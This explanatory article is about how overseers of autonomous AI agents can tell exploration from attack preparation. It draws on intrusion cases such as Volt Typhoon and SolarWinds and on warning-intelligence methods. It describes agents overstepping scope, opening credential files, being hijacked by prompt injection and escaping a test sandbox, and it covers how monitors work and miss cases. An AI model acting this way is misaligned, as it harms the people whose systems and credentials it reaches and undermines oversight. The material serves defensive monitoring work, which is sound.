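# Telling reconnaissance from attack preparation when monitoring autonomous AI agents

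## What is the difference between exploring and preparing an attack?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Companies leave agents to work for hours on software, data and research with nobody approving each step. An agent's overseers, meaning the people and automated systems that watch it and can stop it, sometimes find it acting outside its task, for example by reading unrelated files or probing a machine that nobody mentioned to it. The agent may only be looking around, cutting a corner to get the task done, or collecting what it would need to do damage. For the first several steps, all three can leave the same log. The problem became real in 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems, according to a technical report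 OpenAI published that August.

Reconnaissance is gathering information about systems, people or defences without yet securing the means to harm them. Attack preparation is securing the means for a harmful action not yet taken, whether credentials (passwords, keys and tokens that open accounts), lasting access, or files put in place for later. An overseer can often see whether an agent has secured any of these, but it is much harder to see what they are for, and the definition of attack preparation depends on both.

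### What an agent can touch, and what it may

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, usually called a framework, turns some of that text into actions. The model writes a command, the framework runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. So an agent can reach whatever its account and machine can reach. To limit this, developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep their actions from reaching other systems. OpenAI's research sandbox gave each agent a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software packages, with separate controls on network traffic. Some tasks were meant to run without internet access, while others needed limited access to web pages or packages.

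Scope is the set of systems, data and methods that people have authorised the agent to use for its task. An agent can stay inside its sandbox and still be far out of scope, because the sandbox doesn't block access to every file the agent isn't authorised to use.

Usually nobody writes the scope down either, so the agent has to infer it. To measure how often agents overstep, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Overeager Coding Agents*) built 500 harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, that an agent could finish without overstepping, and ran four coding agents on them about 7,500 times in all. On paired versions of the same tasks, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs when only that statement was removed. The framework, meaning the agent product built around the model, mattered even more. Claude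 Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs depending on the framework, and the rates were lowest in the one that stops to ask before continuing. Overstepping is therefore evidence about an agent's permission settings at least as much as about its model.

Their definition of overstepping is worth having in full, because it does without motives. An action *op* is "overeager" if

*op* ∉ *A*, and (*op* changes something, or *op* reads something in *R*)

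where *A* is the set of actions that the user's request authorises, openly or by implication, and *R* is a list of sensitive places fixed beforehand, such as the folder that holds login keys. Intentions that never turn into an action don't count. This makes the definition usable, and it also means that a clumsy agent and a hostile one can get exactly the same score.

Overseers of a busy agent can't read everything it does, so they use a monitor, which is an automated system (often another AI model) that reads the agent's actions or reasoning and raises alerts. Current models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they act or answer, but some monitors deliberately ignore it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. Anthropic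 treats chain-of-thought monitoring as a complement, for cases where the actions look fine but the reasoning doesn't.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists were dividing intrusions into stages long before there were agents to watch. A standard scheme is the "kill chain" that Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), drew up at the defence company Lockheed Martin. Its seven stages run as follows:

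1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects a target.
2. Weaponization: the intruder builds a malicious file.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs.
5. Installation: the code sets up a lasting way in.
6. Command and control: the way in connects to a machine the intruder controls.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what the intrusion was for, such as stealing or destroying data.

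Only the last stage achieves the attacker's purpose. The scheme is useful in practice because a defender who stops any earlier stage prevents the ones after it.

This staged model fits agents badly, because an outside intruder needs six stages to get a working command line inside a network, while an agent is given one with its task. ATT&CK fits better. It is a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour, maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, and it sorts techniques under 15 "tactics", or goals. MITRE defines Reconnaissance as gathering information to plan future operations, such as staff names, network addresses and software versions. Resource Development covers what an intruder acquires to support an operation, including rented servers, fake or stolen accounts, malware, and tools uploaded where the intruder can reach them later. MITRE describes Discovery as gathering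 information once inside, to get oriented before deciding how to act, often using only the tools that come with the operating system.

Because an agent starts inside the target, its exploring is nearly always what MITRE calls Discovery. Attack preparation is closest to MITRE's Resource Development, but it also includes two tactics carried out within the target: Credential Access (stealing account names and passwords) and Persistence (keeping a foothold). The boundary between exploring and preparing is unclear for credentials. MITRE classes gathering a victim's credentials as Reconnaissance, since they are information about the victim. But anyone who reads a password can also use it, so an agent can go from exploring to preparing by opening a file.

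The larger problem with borrowing these categories is that every entry in ATT&CK describes something an adversary does. Classifying an action as Discovery explains what an adversary would want from it, but doesn't establish that there is one. Plenty of innocent software lists the machines on a network, so MITRE, in *Detection of Remote System Discovery* (2025), advises operators of industrial control systems not to raise an alert on such listing alone, but to check whether the machine doing it has a role that authorises it and whether it has departed from its usual behaviour.

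### The failing build

An invented case will serve from here on. A developer finds that last night's build has failed, a build being the automated process that assembles a program from its source code and tests it. The developer asks an agent to repair it and goes into a meeting. The request is one sentence long and mentions neither other machines nor passwords. The agent has a command line on a machine in the company's network and a copy of the project. It reads the error log, and then it

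1. lists the other machines on its network,
2. opens a file of credentials that lies outside the project's folder, and
3. tries one of those credentials on one of the machines.

At the third step the monitor raises an alert.

In ATT&CK, the first step is Remote System Discovery, a technique under Discovery. The second matches Credentials In Files, a technique under Credential Access. The third, if the login works, allows Lateral Movement, the tactic of moving from machine to machine. By Qu and colleagues' definition, the listing probably isn't even overeager, since it changes nothing and reads nothing sensitive. Opening the file is overeager unless the request somehow authorised it.

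Real agents do nearly this. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking anyone, searched configuration files for other keys that might work.

### Five explanations

What is the agent in the example doing? At least five answers fit the log, and each calls for something different from the overseer.

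1. *The task needs it.* The build fetches a component from an internal server, and the project's own instructions, which the overseer hasn't read, name that file as the place to find the password. Nothing is wrong. The overseer should let the agent carry on and write the permission down, so that the same alert doesn't return tomorrow.

2. *The agent is confused about its scope.* It has taken a shared machine for a spare test server, or live passwords for dummy ones. Anthropic calls this an honest mistake about the "blast radius" of an action. The overseer should stop the agent, check whether the login changed anything, and state the boundary. Correction has a good chance of working, because the agent was not pushing against a limit it had recognised.

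3. *It is pursuing the task by forbidden means.* The agent had enough in front of it to tell that the credential was for somebody else's use, and it used the credential anyway because that would get the build to pass. This is a close relative of reward hacking, which is scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend. The overseer should block the login, replace the exposed credential and cut back the agent's access. The model's developer should hear about it too, since a habit picked up in training will turn up again in other people's builds.

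4. *Instructions planted in something it read have hijacked it.* Security researchers call this prompt injection. An outsider has hidden text in, say, the documentation of a software package, telling any agent that reads it to go and collect passwords. Explaining the scope to this agent again is useless. The overseer has to end the session, find the text, check every other agent that may have read it, and assume that the outsider now has the credential.

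5. *It is preparing harm for a purpose of its own.* The repair is just the occasion, and the credential is for later. Here the overseer should stop the agent, preserve the full record, and suspend other running copies of the same model, which may well share the purpose. A helpful message about which action set off the alarm would be a mistake.

The last four correspond roughly to the reasons Anthropic gives for an agent taking a dangerous action. Anthropic tuned its monitor to overeagerness and honest mistakes because those were the cases it had examples of. When its Claude 4.6 models were the latest, it wrote that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. It has since released newer models, and the statement shouldn't be taken to cover them.

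The agent is preparing an attack in two of the five cases, when it has been hijacked and when it has a purpose of its own. In a hijacking, the purpose belongs to a person elsewhere. In the confusion and forbidden-means cases, the agent exceeds its scope but does not plan harm. A survey of the field, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), describes unrequested extra actions on a legitimate task as neither malicious nor a policy violation in the traditional sense, which may be why security teams lack a ready procedure for them. In *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark of 10,000 runs on harmless requests, agents took unauthorised extra actions in 19.51% of runs. In one data-migration task, all four agents shown copied live credentials into files where they did not belong. The tasks were designed to draw out this behaviour, so the rate is not an estimate for everyday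 work, but the results show that an agent can mishandle credentials without any hostile instruction.

### What a wrong guess costs

Anthropic argues that the first response to a dangerous action should be to block it, whatever the explanation. In its system, the blocked agent is told the reason and looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system halts the agent and brings in a human if one is available. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to only one retry. This rule is hard to fault at the moment of the alert, but it gives less guidance for the hour that follows. In the failing-build case, the agent has already read the file by the time the monitor blocks the login, and somebody has to decide whether to replace every password in it, hunt for planted text, or shut down other agents.

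An overseer who mistakes exploration for attack preparation may overreact, for example by suspending every copy of a model across a company because one test server had a misleading name. Smaller false alarms do harm as they accumulate. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and that over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Similarly, an overseer who has dismissed forty harmless alerts about credentials is less likely to check the next one carefully.

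An overly charitable explanation of an agent's behaviour causes different problems depending on the true cause. If the overseer mistakes a hijacking for overeagerness, the planted text stays in place for the next agent to read. If the overseer mistakes an agent with its own purpose for a confused one and writes a clearer instruction, the agent complies but still has the password. Overly charitable judgements are also common in everyday cases of overeagerness. When Anthropic tested its monitor on 52 real overeager actions, the monitor let 17% through. In most of the misses the company examined, the monitor had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for more than it covered. In the failing build example, this would mean treating a forbidden method as something the task required.

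An agent with a harmless motive can still cause a large loss. Qu and colleagues cite a coding agent that erased a company's production database and its backup during a routine migration in 2026.

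## Why can defenders so rarely read an intruder's purpose from the intrusion?

Governments were struggling to work out what intruders wanted long before anyone supervised AI agents. In 1998, while tension with Iraq was high, intruders got into the US military's logistics and communications networks, and the general in charge of information operations worried that they could delay a deployment. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) recounts that investigators eventually traced the break-in to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. The general may well have been right that the access was enough to delay a deployment, but the teenagers didn't want to do that.

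### One set of steps for spies and saboteurs

Herbert Lin, a cyber policy specialist, divides an intrusion into three parts and explains them with a filing cabinet. Access is a path to the cabinet, a vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick, and the payload is whatever the intruder does once the drawer is open. Lin argues in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012) that spying and attack use the same access and vulnerabilities and differ only in the payload.

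A finer division comes from Gary Brown, a former senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, the military headquarters for operations on computer networks. Brown (2015), in *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack*, lists five steps that every operation needs:

| Step | What a spy gets from it | What a saboteur gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A weakly defended system that holds secrets | A weakly defended system worth breaking |
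| Penetration | A way in, ideally with an administrator's rights | The same |
| Presence | The ability to come back as new documents arrive | The ability to come back on the chosen day |
| Exploitation | Copies of documents and mail | Knowledge of how the system works and how to damage it |
| Harm | An advantage over the victim, gained from the information | Damaged data, computers or industrial equipment |

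Brown argues that penetration, presence and exploitation can be the same in spying and sabotage, and that only the harm differs. Presence can look the same because passwords change and software gets updated, so anyone who wants to return needs more than one way in, whatever they plan to do there. A spy may also have to stay for days or weeks, since large downloads must be spread out to avoid notice. Penetration can look the same because an administrator's rights allow a person both to copy and to delete every file on a system, so a spy who gains those rights could also use them for sabotage.

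Spies use what they steal outside the victim's network, in a ministry or a weapons laboratory. A finished spying operation and an unfinished sabotage operation can therefore look the same to the defender, because in both cases somebody got in, looked around, and still has a way back.

Finding the intruder's software doesn't establish the intruder's purpose either. Spying software needs a channel to send back what it finds. Lin points out that if the channel runs both ways, the owner can remotely update software that has been copying files so that it destroys them instead. Some intruders first install little more than a scanner and an updater, then decide what else to install once they know what they have reached.

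### Preparing the operational environment

Armed forces call the work that comes before an attack "operational preparation of the environment". The US Department of Defense's 2010 definition of the cyber version, quoted by Buchanan and Cunningham, covers two activities. The first, reconnaissance, is identifying data, configurations and physical structures to find a system's weaknesses. The second is ensuring access to the system, or control over it, during expected hostilities. This is pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping access to a system so that it can be disrupted later.

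A powerful cyber attack has to fit one particular network, which the attacker can learn only from inside it, whereas a state can design and test a missile at home. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, followed months if not years of reconnaissance with separate spying software, and its code would have been useless against centrifuges in North Korea. Some attacks need no such preparation, such as when Iranian hackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic in 2012, but Buchanan and Cunningham note that this did little damage.

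Nearly every serious attack has a long opening phase that looks like spying, but the law treats the two differently. International law largely leaves espionage unregulated, while the UN Charter forbids the use of force. Brown doesn't clearly place preparation in either category. He calls pre-positioning a category of its own, but then analyses it as intelligence work that a victim could mistake for aggression. He also says a victim could see it as equivalent to planting explosives for later. A second article by Brown, *Spying and Fighting in Cyberspace* (2016), argues that a state can't respond well to an operation it has misclassified, and proposes a method for sorting operations into espionage and uses of force. Lin adds that the victim may date an attack from the day the intruder planted the software, while the intruder may date it from the day of activation.

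### Intruding in self-defence

Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that even when an intruder means no harm, this often won't help the defender, because states also break into each other's networks to protect themselves. The US National Security Agency, for instance, broke into computers that Chinese operators were using for their own intrusions and learned who their past victims and future targets were.

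The book applies the security dilemma, an old idea from international relations in which one state's precautions frighten another into taking its own. As a review in Lawfare, a website on national security law, summarises the argument, states must get into foreign networks in advance to build offensive options, and the best defence also requires getting into them. States therefore intrude wherever they can, while treating every intrusion against themselves as a threat.

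A victim has reason to fear even a precautionary intrusion. Defense One (2017) considers the case of American implants placed in Russian systems as a precaution. Once the implants work, nothing stops a later American leader from using them to attack, so Russia has to plan for that leader too. An intruder who wanted to reassure the victim would have to reveal which networks it was in, and would then lose its access. Even then, Buchanan and Cunningham argue, the reassurance would mean little, because the intruder could use the same access for a new purpose a week later.

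Timing makes the misreading worse. Lin expects states to scan their networks hardest during a crisis, and such scans turn up implants that have been there for years. Officials then discover an old spying operation just when they fear an attack.

The claim that victims struggle to tell spying from attack preparation is much better supported than the claim that this confusion leads to fighting. Studies based on past incidents, surveys and simulations have found little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation, and Buchanan and Cunningham concede that their own evidence could support the view that there is no such risk. None of the studies covers a military crisis between great powers with modern cyber forces, because none had occurred by then.

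### Ukraine, 2015

In December 2015, intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. They had entered the office networks of regional power distributors months earlier through emails with malicious attachments. They collected employees' credentials, used them to reach the control systems, and finally opened the circuit breakers remotely. A review of the attack, which Buchanan and Cunningham quote, found that the attackers' greatest strength was their ability "to perform long-term reconnaissance operations", rather than their tools or expertise.

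A defender who discovers these intruders in the summer would see that they have a foothold in the office network, are collecting passwords, and are learning how the company works. Each of these findings belongs in both columns of the table above.

The defender might also have been right to call it spying. Buchanan and Cunningham cite some evidence that the operation began as espionage and turned into an attack only later. If so, a defender who read the intruders' purpose correctly in the spring would still not have been protected in December. Better forensics might not have helped, because for part of the year there may have been no plan to cut the power.

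### Volt Typhoon

On 7 February 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI judged "with high confidence" that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, was pre-positioning itself in American infrastructure, which is further than investigators usually go. They said the group wanted to be able to move from office networks to operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment, and disrupt it in a crisis or war. Agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-signed the advisory, although Canada's thought the direct threat to its own infrastructure was probably lower. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) gives several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others.

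The choice of targets was probably the strongest evidence of the group's purpose. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the US mainland and in territories including Guam, which hosts major American bases. Some were small organisations that mattered only because they served larger ones or important locations. The agencies found this choice, together with the group's behaviour, inconsistent with traditional espionage.

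The data the intruders collected supports the same conclusion. Once they had working accounts, they did little except explore, and private-sector investigators reported that they left the victims' data in place. In one case, however, they probably took archives of diagrams and documents about control systems, relays and switchgear from a file server. Such documents are far more useful for planning damage to a utility than for gathering intelligence on the Pentagon.

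They also kept renewing their access. At one victim they probably copied the database of account passwords from three central servers over four years, and at another they took it twice in nine months. In some networks they had kept access for at least five years. This is weak evidence on its own, since a patient spy would do the same. It is more informative combined with the previous point, because a patient spy would normally take something other than passwords.

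Finally, the intruders got close to the controls. At a water utility, they moved around for nine months and reached a server next to the operational equipment, where they looked through saved connections that may have led to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. In another intrusion, they got into one control system and could have moved to a second. This access mostly shows what they could have done, but getting it took deliberate effort, and there was little there for a spy to read.

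The judgement took a long time and required evidence from many victims. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, date the group's access from mid-2021 and note that Microsoft had only medium confidence in a similar conclusion in May 2023. The American agencies reached high confidence after working on incidents at several organisations, and they may also have had secret intelligence that a public advisory would leave out. The water utility probably couldn't have reached the same conclusion from its own logs.

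Later findings mostly support the agencies. CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* describes how intruders had access to the operational network of a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for nearly a year, seeking operating procedures and the layout of the grid. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports that Dragos, an industrial security company, found the group was still attacking American utilities through 2025. Some of the breaches may never be discovered. In October 2026 researchers described Silent Train, a covert network of hijacked, rapidly rotating devices that the group had used to get into hundreds of infrastructure networks (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*).

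Two newer findings make Volt Typhoon's purpose harder to infer. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) lists government and defence networks, which are obvious targets for espionage, among the targets of the same three-year operation. Dragos (2026) linked Volt Typhoon's operations to a separate group, SYLVANITE, which according to the SANS Institute concentrates on breaking in and then hands the access to others. When one group gains access for another, its behaviour during the break-in is poor evidence of what the second group will do.

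Even people who accept that this is pre-positioning disagree about its purpose. Air University's *Operational Preparation of the Homeland* interprets it as a plan to slow American forces in a crisis by paralysing the civilian systems they rely on. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap* (2026), interpret it as a source of leverage in peacetime as well as a means of disruption in war, and an intruder can have leverage without ever using the access. Preparation also may not reflect any decision to attack. Peterson (2019), in *Gentlemen Do Not Read Each Others' Mail*, predicts that people will come to think it was naive to expect responsible governments to stay out of one another's power and water systems.

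### SolarWinds

In December 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence officers had hidden code in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the update. The intruders used the access it gave them to read mail and documents at far fewer of these customers, including nine US federal agencies and about a hundred companies.

People largely agreed on the basic facts of the SolarWinds intrusion but disagreed about what to call it. Senator Dick Durbin called it virtually a declaration of war. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, refused to treat it as ordinary espionage because it had put the whole supply of trusted software at risk. In January 2021 the FBI, CISA, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence jointly described it as an intelligence-gathering effort. A month later Anne Neuberger,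 the White House official leading the response, said an intrusion of this scale was more than a single case of espionage because it could become disruptive. The law professor Jack Goldsmith responded to the outrage by saying that American agencies do much the same to other countries.

Those who called the intrusion espionage were describing what the intruders had done, while most of those who wanted a stronger word were describing what the intruders could have done next with the same access. More forensic work would not have settled this disagreement. Scholars were already having a broader version of it in the roundtable *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest* before the intrusion came to light. One contribution points out that the label affects policy, because new efforts to agree on norms matter more if cyber conflict is something other than an intelligence contest.

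### Do targets, tools and restraint give the purpose away?

An intruder's purpose is sometimes clear, as in an example Brown gives. In 2008, malware from a flash drive spread through the US military's classified networks, searched for information and tried to send it out. Nobody reported that it could do damage, so it was unlikely to be mistaken for anything but spying. Brown also makes the best case for judging intruders by their targets. States don't store secrets on the systems that run waterworks, so information from such a system is useful for almost nothing except planning an attack on it.

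This suggests a target-value test, which compares what the target is worth to a spy with what it is worth to a saboteur. The test works well for Volt Typhoon, at least for the utilities. In Ukraine it would have raised a justified alarm about intruders inside a power distributor, although if the operation began as espionage, the alarm would have come before there was an attack to detect. For SolarWinds the test suggests spying, since ministries hold many secrets. But ministries are also worth disrupting, and their value to a spy doesn't rule out sabotage.

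A target with nothing worth reading is therefore evidence against spying, but the presence of secrets does little to rule out sabotage. Even the first inference can fail, because an intruder may break into one system only to reach another. Thieves reached the payment data of the American retailer Target with credentials stolen from its air-conditioning contractor. Buchanan and Cunningham likewise treat an industrial target as a sometimes misleading hint of the intruder's purpose.

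An intruder's tools are less helpful for judging purpose than the 2008 case suggests. Brown notes that in the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the same malware copied the company's data and then deleted it. Volt Typhoon rarely used malware after breaking in, relying instead on valid accounts and the administrative tools already installed, so investigators had little malware to analyze.

An intruder's restraint can suggest either spying or preparation for an attack. The SolarWinds intruders passed over most of the thousands of networks open to them and collected information from the rest, which fits a spy choosing the valuable ones. Volt Typhoon kept returning to its victims but mostly took only what it needed to get in again, and the agencies read this as a sign of pre-positioning. Both readings are reasonable because the two groups held back from different things. A report of "low activity"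 is therefore useless unless the analyst specifies which activity was missing. Warning analysts have formal methods for comparing rival explanations in this way.

### Which tests carry over to an agent

An overseer has one large advantage over CISA because it knows the agent's task. It can therefore turn the target-value test into a task-value test by checking what each file or machine could contribute to the job. In the failing-build case, the repair may require a password from the credential file, but it never requires the keys to the company's backups.

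The same asymmetry applies to the files an agent opens. Opening a file that helps with the task doesn't prove good intentions, because a password that fixes the build may also give access to other things. Opening a file that doesn't help is evidence against the explanation that the task required it, but a confused agent may also open such files. So may an agent looking for a way around an obstacle, like the thieves who got in through the air-conditioning contractor.

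An overseer can infer almost nothing about an agent's purpose from the tools it uses. Volt Typhoon was distinctive for working with whatever was already installed, but every agent works that way.

Restraint is a more promising sign, provided the overseer checks what the agent did with the access it gained. An agent that finds a password and immediately tries it on the build server is behaving as if it needs to repair a build. An agent that collects passwords and uses none of them would be closer to the pattern that worried the American agencies. However, the agencies needed years of records from many victims to see that pattern, and a single agent session may last only hours. Overseers who never compare sessions, or copies of the same model, would see about as little of the pattern as a single water utility would.

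Buchanan's dilemma mostly doesn't apply to AI agents, because an agent has no country to protect and an overseer can throw it off a server without risking war. The nearest equivalent is an agent that probes a machine to check that it is secure, and an overseer who doesn't want that can forbid it and lose little. Overseers can also keep better records. Volt Typhoon deleted selected logs, whereas an overseer can store every command somewhere the agent can't reach, often together with the agent's written reasoning, whose value as evidence is a separate question.

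Lin's point about remote updates applies fully to AI agents, because prompt injection can change an agent's purpose mid-session while its account, tools and access stay the same. If an overseer investigates an alert at ten o'clock and finds a harmless explanation, that finding covers only the agent's purpose at that time. The overseer has to investigate again if the agent has since read outside content.

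## How do warning analysts infer intent, and why do they fail?

Armies, like intruders in a network, have to look around and get into position before they attack. They also move troops and stockpile supplies when they are training, or when they want to frighten a neighbour into giving way. Warning analysts notice such preparations and tell a government what they probably mean while it can still act. The United States made this a permanent profession after the Second World War, with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in mind. Cynthia Grabo, a veteran warning analyst, described the methods in a classified manual, *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972). A shortened public version, *Anticipating Surprise*, came out in 2002.

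### Indicator lists

Warning analysts' basic tool is a list of events to look for. Around 1948, American agencies began listing the steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. They called each step an indicator, meaning an observable event that analysts expect if a given hypothesis about an actor's plans is true. Grabo reserves the word "indication" for evidence that a step is actually under way. For example, cancelling soldiers' leave is an indicator, and a report that a particular division has cancelled leave is an indication. Drawing up the list in advance makes analysts decide what would count as a sign before a crisis gives them reasons to prefer one answer.

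Some entries on analysts' warning lists come from logic, since any attacker has to supply its troops, move or alert them, and give an order. Others come from the enemy's military doctrine. The most valuable come from watching the same army prepare for a real operation. American analysts revised their lists after seeing how the Soviet Union prepared to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968.

A good indicator is a step that an attacker must take and that a government with peaceful plans probably would not. Few steps meet both conditions. Feeding soldiers, for example, is necessary for an attack, but an army on exercise has to do it too. The National Indications Center, which watched for a Soviet attack, had 123 indicators in the early 1960s. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner tried to measure how well these indicators separated one kind of hostile action from another. Five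 people experienced in warning rated a sample of 28 against seven hypotheses, ranging from a surprise attack on the United States to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. When Ramsey and Boerner compared the ratings for eight of the indicators, those for limited war and guerrilla war were almost the same, so those eight were little help in telling which of the two was coming. Even a suspicious step could have several meanings. New Soviet codes might protect preparations for a surprise attack, or they might have no further significance. The raters also disagreed with one another, though less once they had agreed on what the hypotheses meant.

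Counting how many entries on a list have been observed is also a poor way to judge the threat, because a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of them, and spies and satellites will catch only some of those. *Watchman for All Seasons*, an article in the CIA's journal, points out that a Soviet strike using missiles alone would have needed so little preparation that there might have been almost nothing to see.

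Timing is harder still. The early lists sorted preparations into long-range, intermediate and short-range, but the agencies mostly gave this up because it misled people. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 and 21 August 1968 had been at the border since early May. In Hungary in 1956, the same army did everything in a few days. American officials still tended to assume that the evidence would be clearest just before an attack. According to a 1966 national estimate quoted in *Strategic Warning*, warning of a Soviet intention to attack would come no earlier than a few hours beforehand, if at all. Grabo thought the signs could just as well become fewer in the last ten days or two weeks, presumably because most of the preparations were finished by then. Someone reading only the daily reports might then conclude that the danger was passing.

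### Capability and intent

Capability is what an actor could do with what it has, and intent is what it plans to do. Under an old military rule, intelligence officers should estimate only capability. This is good advice for a commander in the field. In November 1950, American and allied forces in Korea kept advancing towards the Chinese border, although they had already met Chinese troops, because their leaders assumed that China did not intend to enter the war in strength. The Chinese offensive at the end of that month nearly destroyed them.

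Grabo accepts the rule for commanders but rejects the idea behind it, that nobody can know intent. She asks her reader to imagine the German High Command looking at the Allied armies in England in the spring of 1944 and deciding that it couldn't judge their purpose. A build-up is evidence of intent because it is expensive, and states seldom pay for one without expecting to use it. The further it departs from normal behaviour, the stronger the evidence. She also doubts that capability is easier to measure than intent. American estimates of the Chinese forces massing in Manchuria in 1950 were probably at most half the true number.

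In *Combating Surprise*, Batchelder (2022) separates static from dynamic capability. An armoured brigade has static capability in its garrison and dynamic capability when it is driving towards a border. It could fight in either case, but somebody had to decide to move it.

This reasoning is weakest when a government builds up its forces to extract concessions. Grabo replies that such a government still intended to attack unless it got what it wanted. That is true if the threat was sincere, but a government that is bluffing has no such intention and must still deploy real forces to be convincing.

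### Comparing explanations in a matrix

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, thought that most analysts work by choosing the explanation that seems likeliest, checking that the evidence agrees with it, and stopping there. His remedy was the analysis of competing hypotheses, usually shortened to ACH, which reached a wide audience through the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives eight steps:

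1. List every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including your own assumptions and anything that ought to have happened but hasn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark how well each item fits each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses where necessary, and delete items that don't help to choose between them.
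5. Rank the hypotheses by trying to disprove them.
6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few items that might be wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones you don't favour.
8. Name future events that would show that things are taking a different course.

Suppose that a large country has massed troops beside a smaller one. The matrix might look like this:

| Sign | Exercise | Pressure for concessions | Invasion |
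|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and artillery arrive at the border | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The troops stay after the exercise was due to end | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| Blood supplies reach the field hospitals | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| The army has not called up the reserves it would need to occupy the country | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |

The arrival of the tanks is the most alarming sign in the table, but it doesn't help an analyst choose among the three hypotheses, because an exercise, a threat and an invasion would all bring tanks to the border. More signs of the same sort wouldn't help either. Heuer compares this to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. The tanks lack what he calls diagnosticity, which is how much more likely an indicator is under one hypothesis than under another. Public statements often lack it too. In his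 example about whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993, he gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's statements, since Saddam could have made them whatever he was planning.

Heuer then ranks the hypotheses by counting the signs that don't fit each one, because an analyst can find plenty of evidence that fits almost any explanation. Two signs don't fit an exercise, while pressure and invasion each have one that doesn't fit. This tie depends on whether a bluffing government would send blood and whether an invading one would come without its reserves. A careful bluffer might send the blood. In that case the third sign also fits pressure, which then ranks first because no signs count against it.

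Heuer also warns analysts not to rule out deception just because they have seen no evidence of it, since a competent deceiver leaves little. He thinks they should reject the possibility only after a systematic search. This advice is sensible, but it includes no guidance on when to stop searching.

### Does the method improve judgement?

After the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons, a 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this kind. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that the agencies promoted them strongly but made little effort to check whether they worked.

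*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the method, known as ACH, on 50 British analysts who had been in the job for 14 months on average. Half of them, chosen at random, spent half a day learning ACH and then used it on a puzzle. The other 25 worked on the same puzzle however they liked. In the puzzle, a captured man belongs to one of four invented tribes, which make up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts knew twelve facts about him, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and how common each was in each tribe. The right answer was the Conda, the tribe with 30% of the population, with a probability of 46%.

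Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose the Conda (36%), compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%), which is practically no difference. The method may even have done some harm, because only 12% of the ACH group took the size of the tribes into account, compared with 52% of the others. A tribe's share of the population is a base rate, meaning how common something is among all the cases examined, and none of Heuer's eight steps involves considering one. The base rate mattered a good deal here because the man fits the Acanda slightly better than the Conda on the twelve facts alone, but there are so few Acanda that the chance of his being one is only 8%.

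The analysts also didn't follow the method closely. Only five of the 25 ranked the tribes purely by the evidence against each, as they had just learned to do, and most added up the evidence for and against. Dhami and colleagues think adding up both sides was the better strategy. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example of how Heuer's rule of counting only the evidence against can go wrong. Under that rule, a hypothesis with four strong points in its favour and one strong point against it loses to a hypothesis with one weak point on each side.

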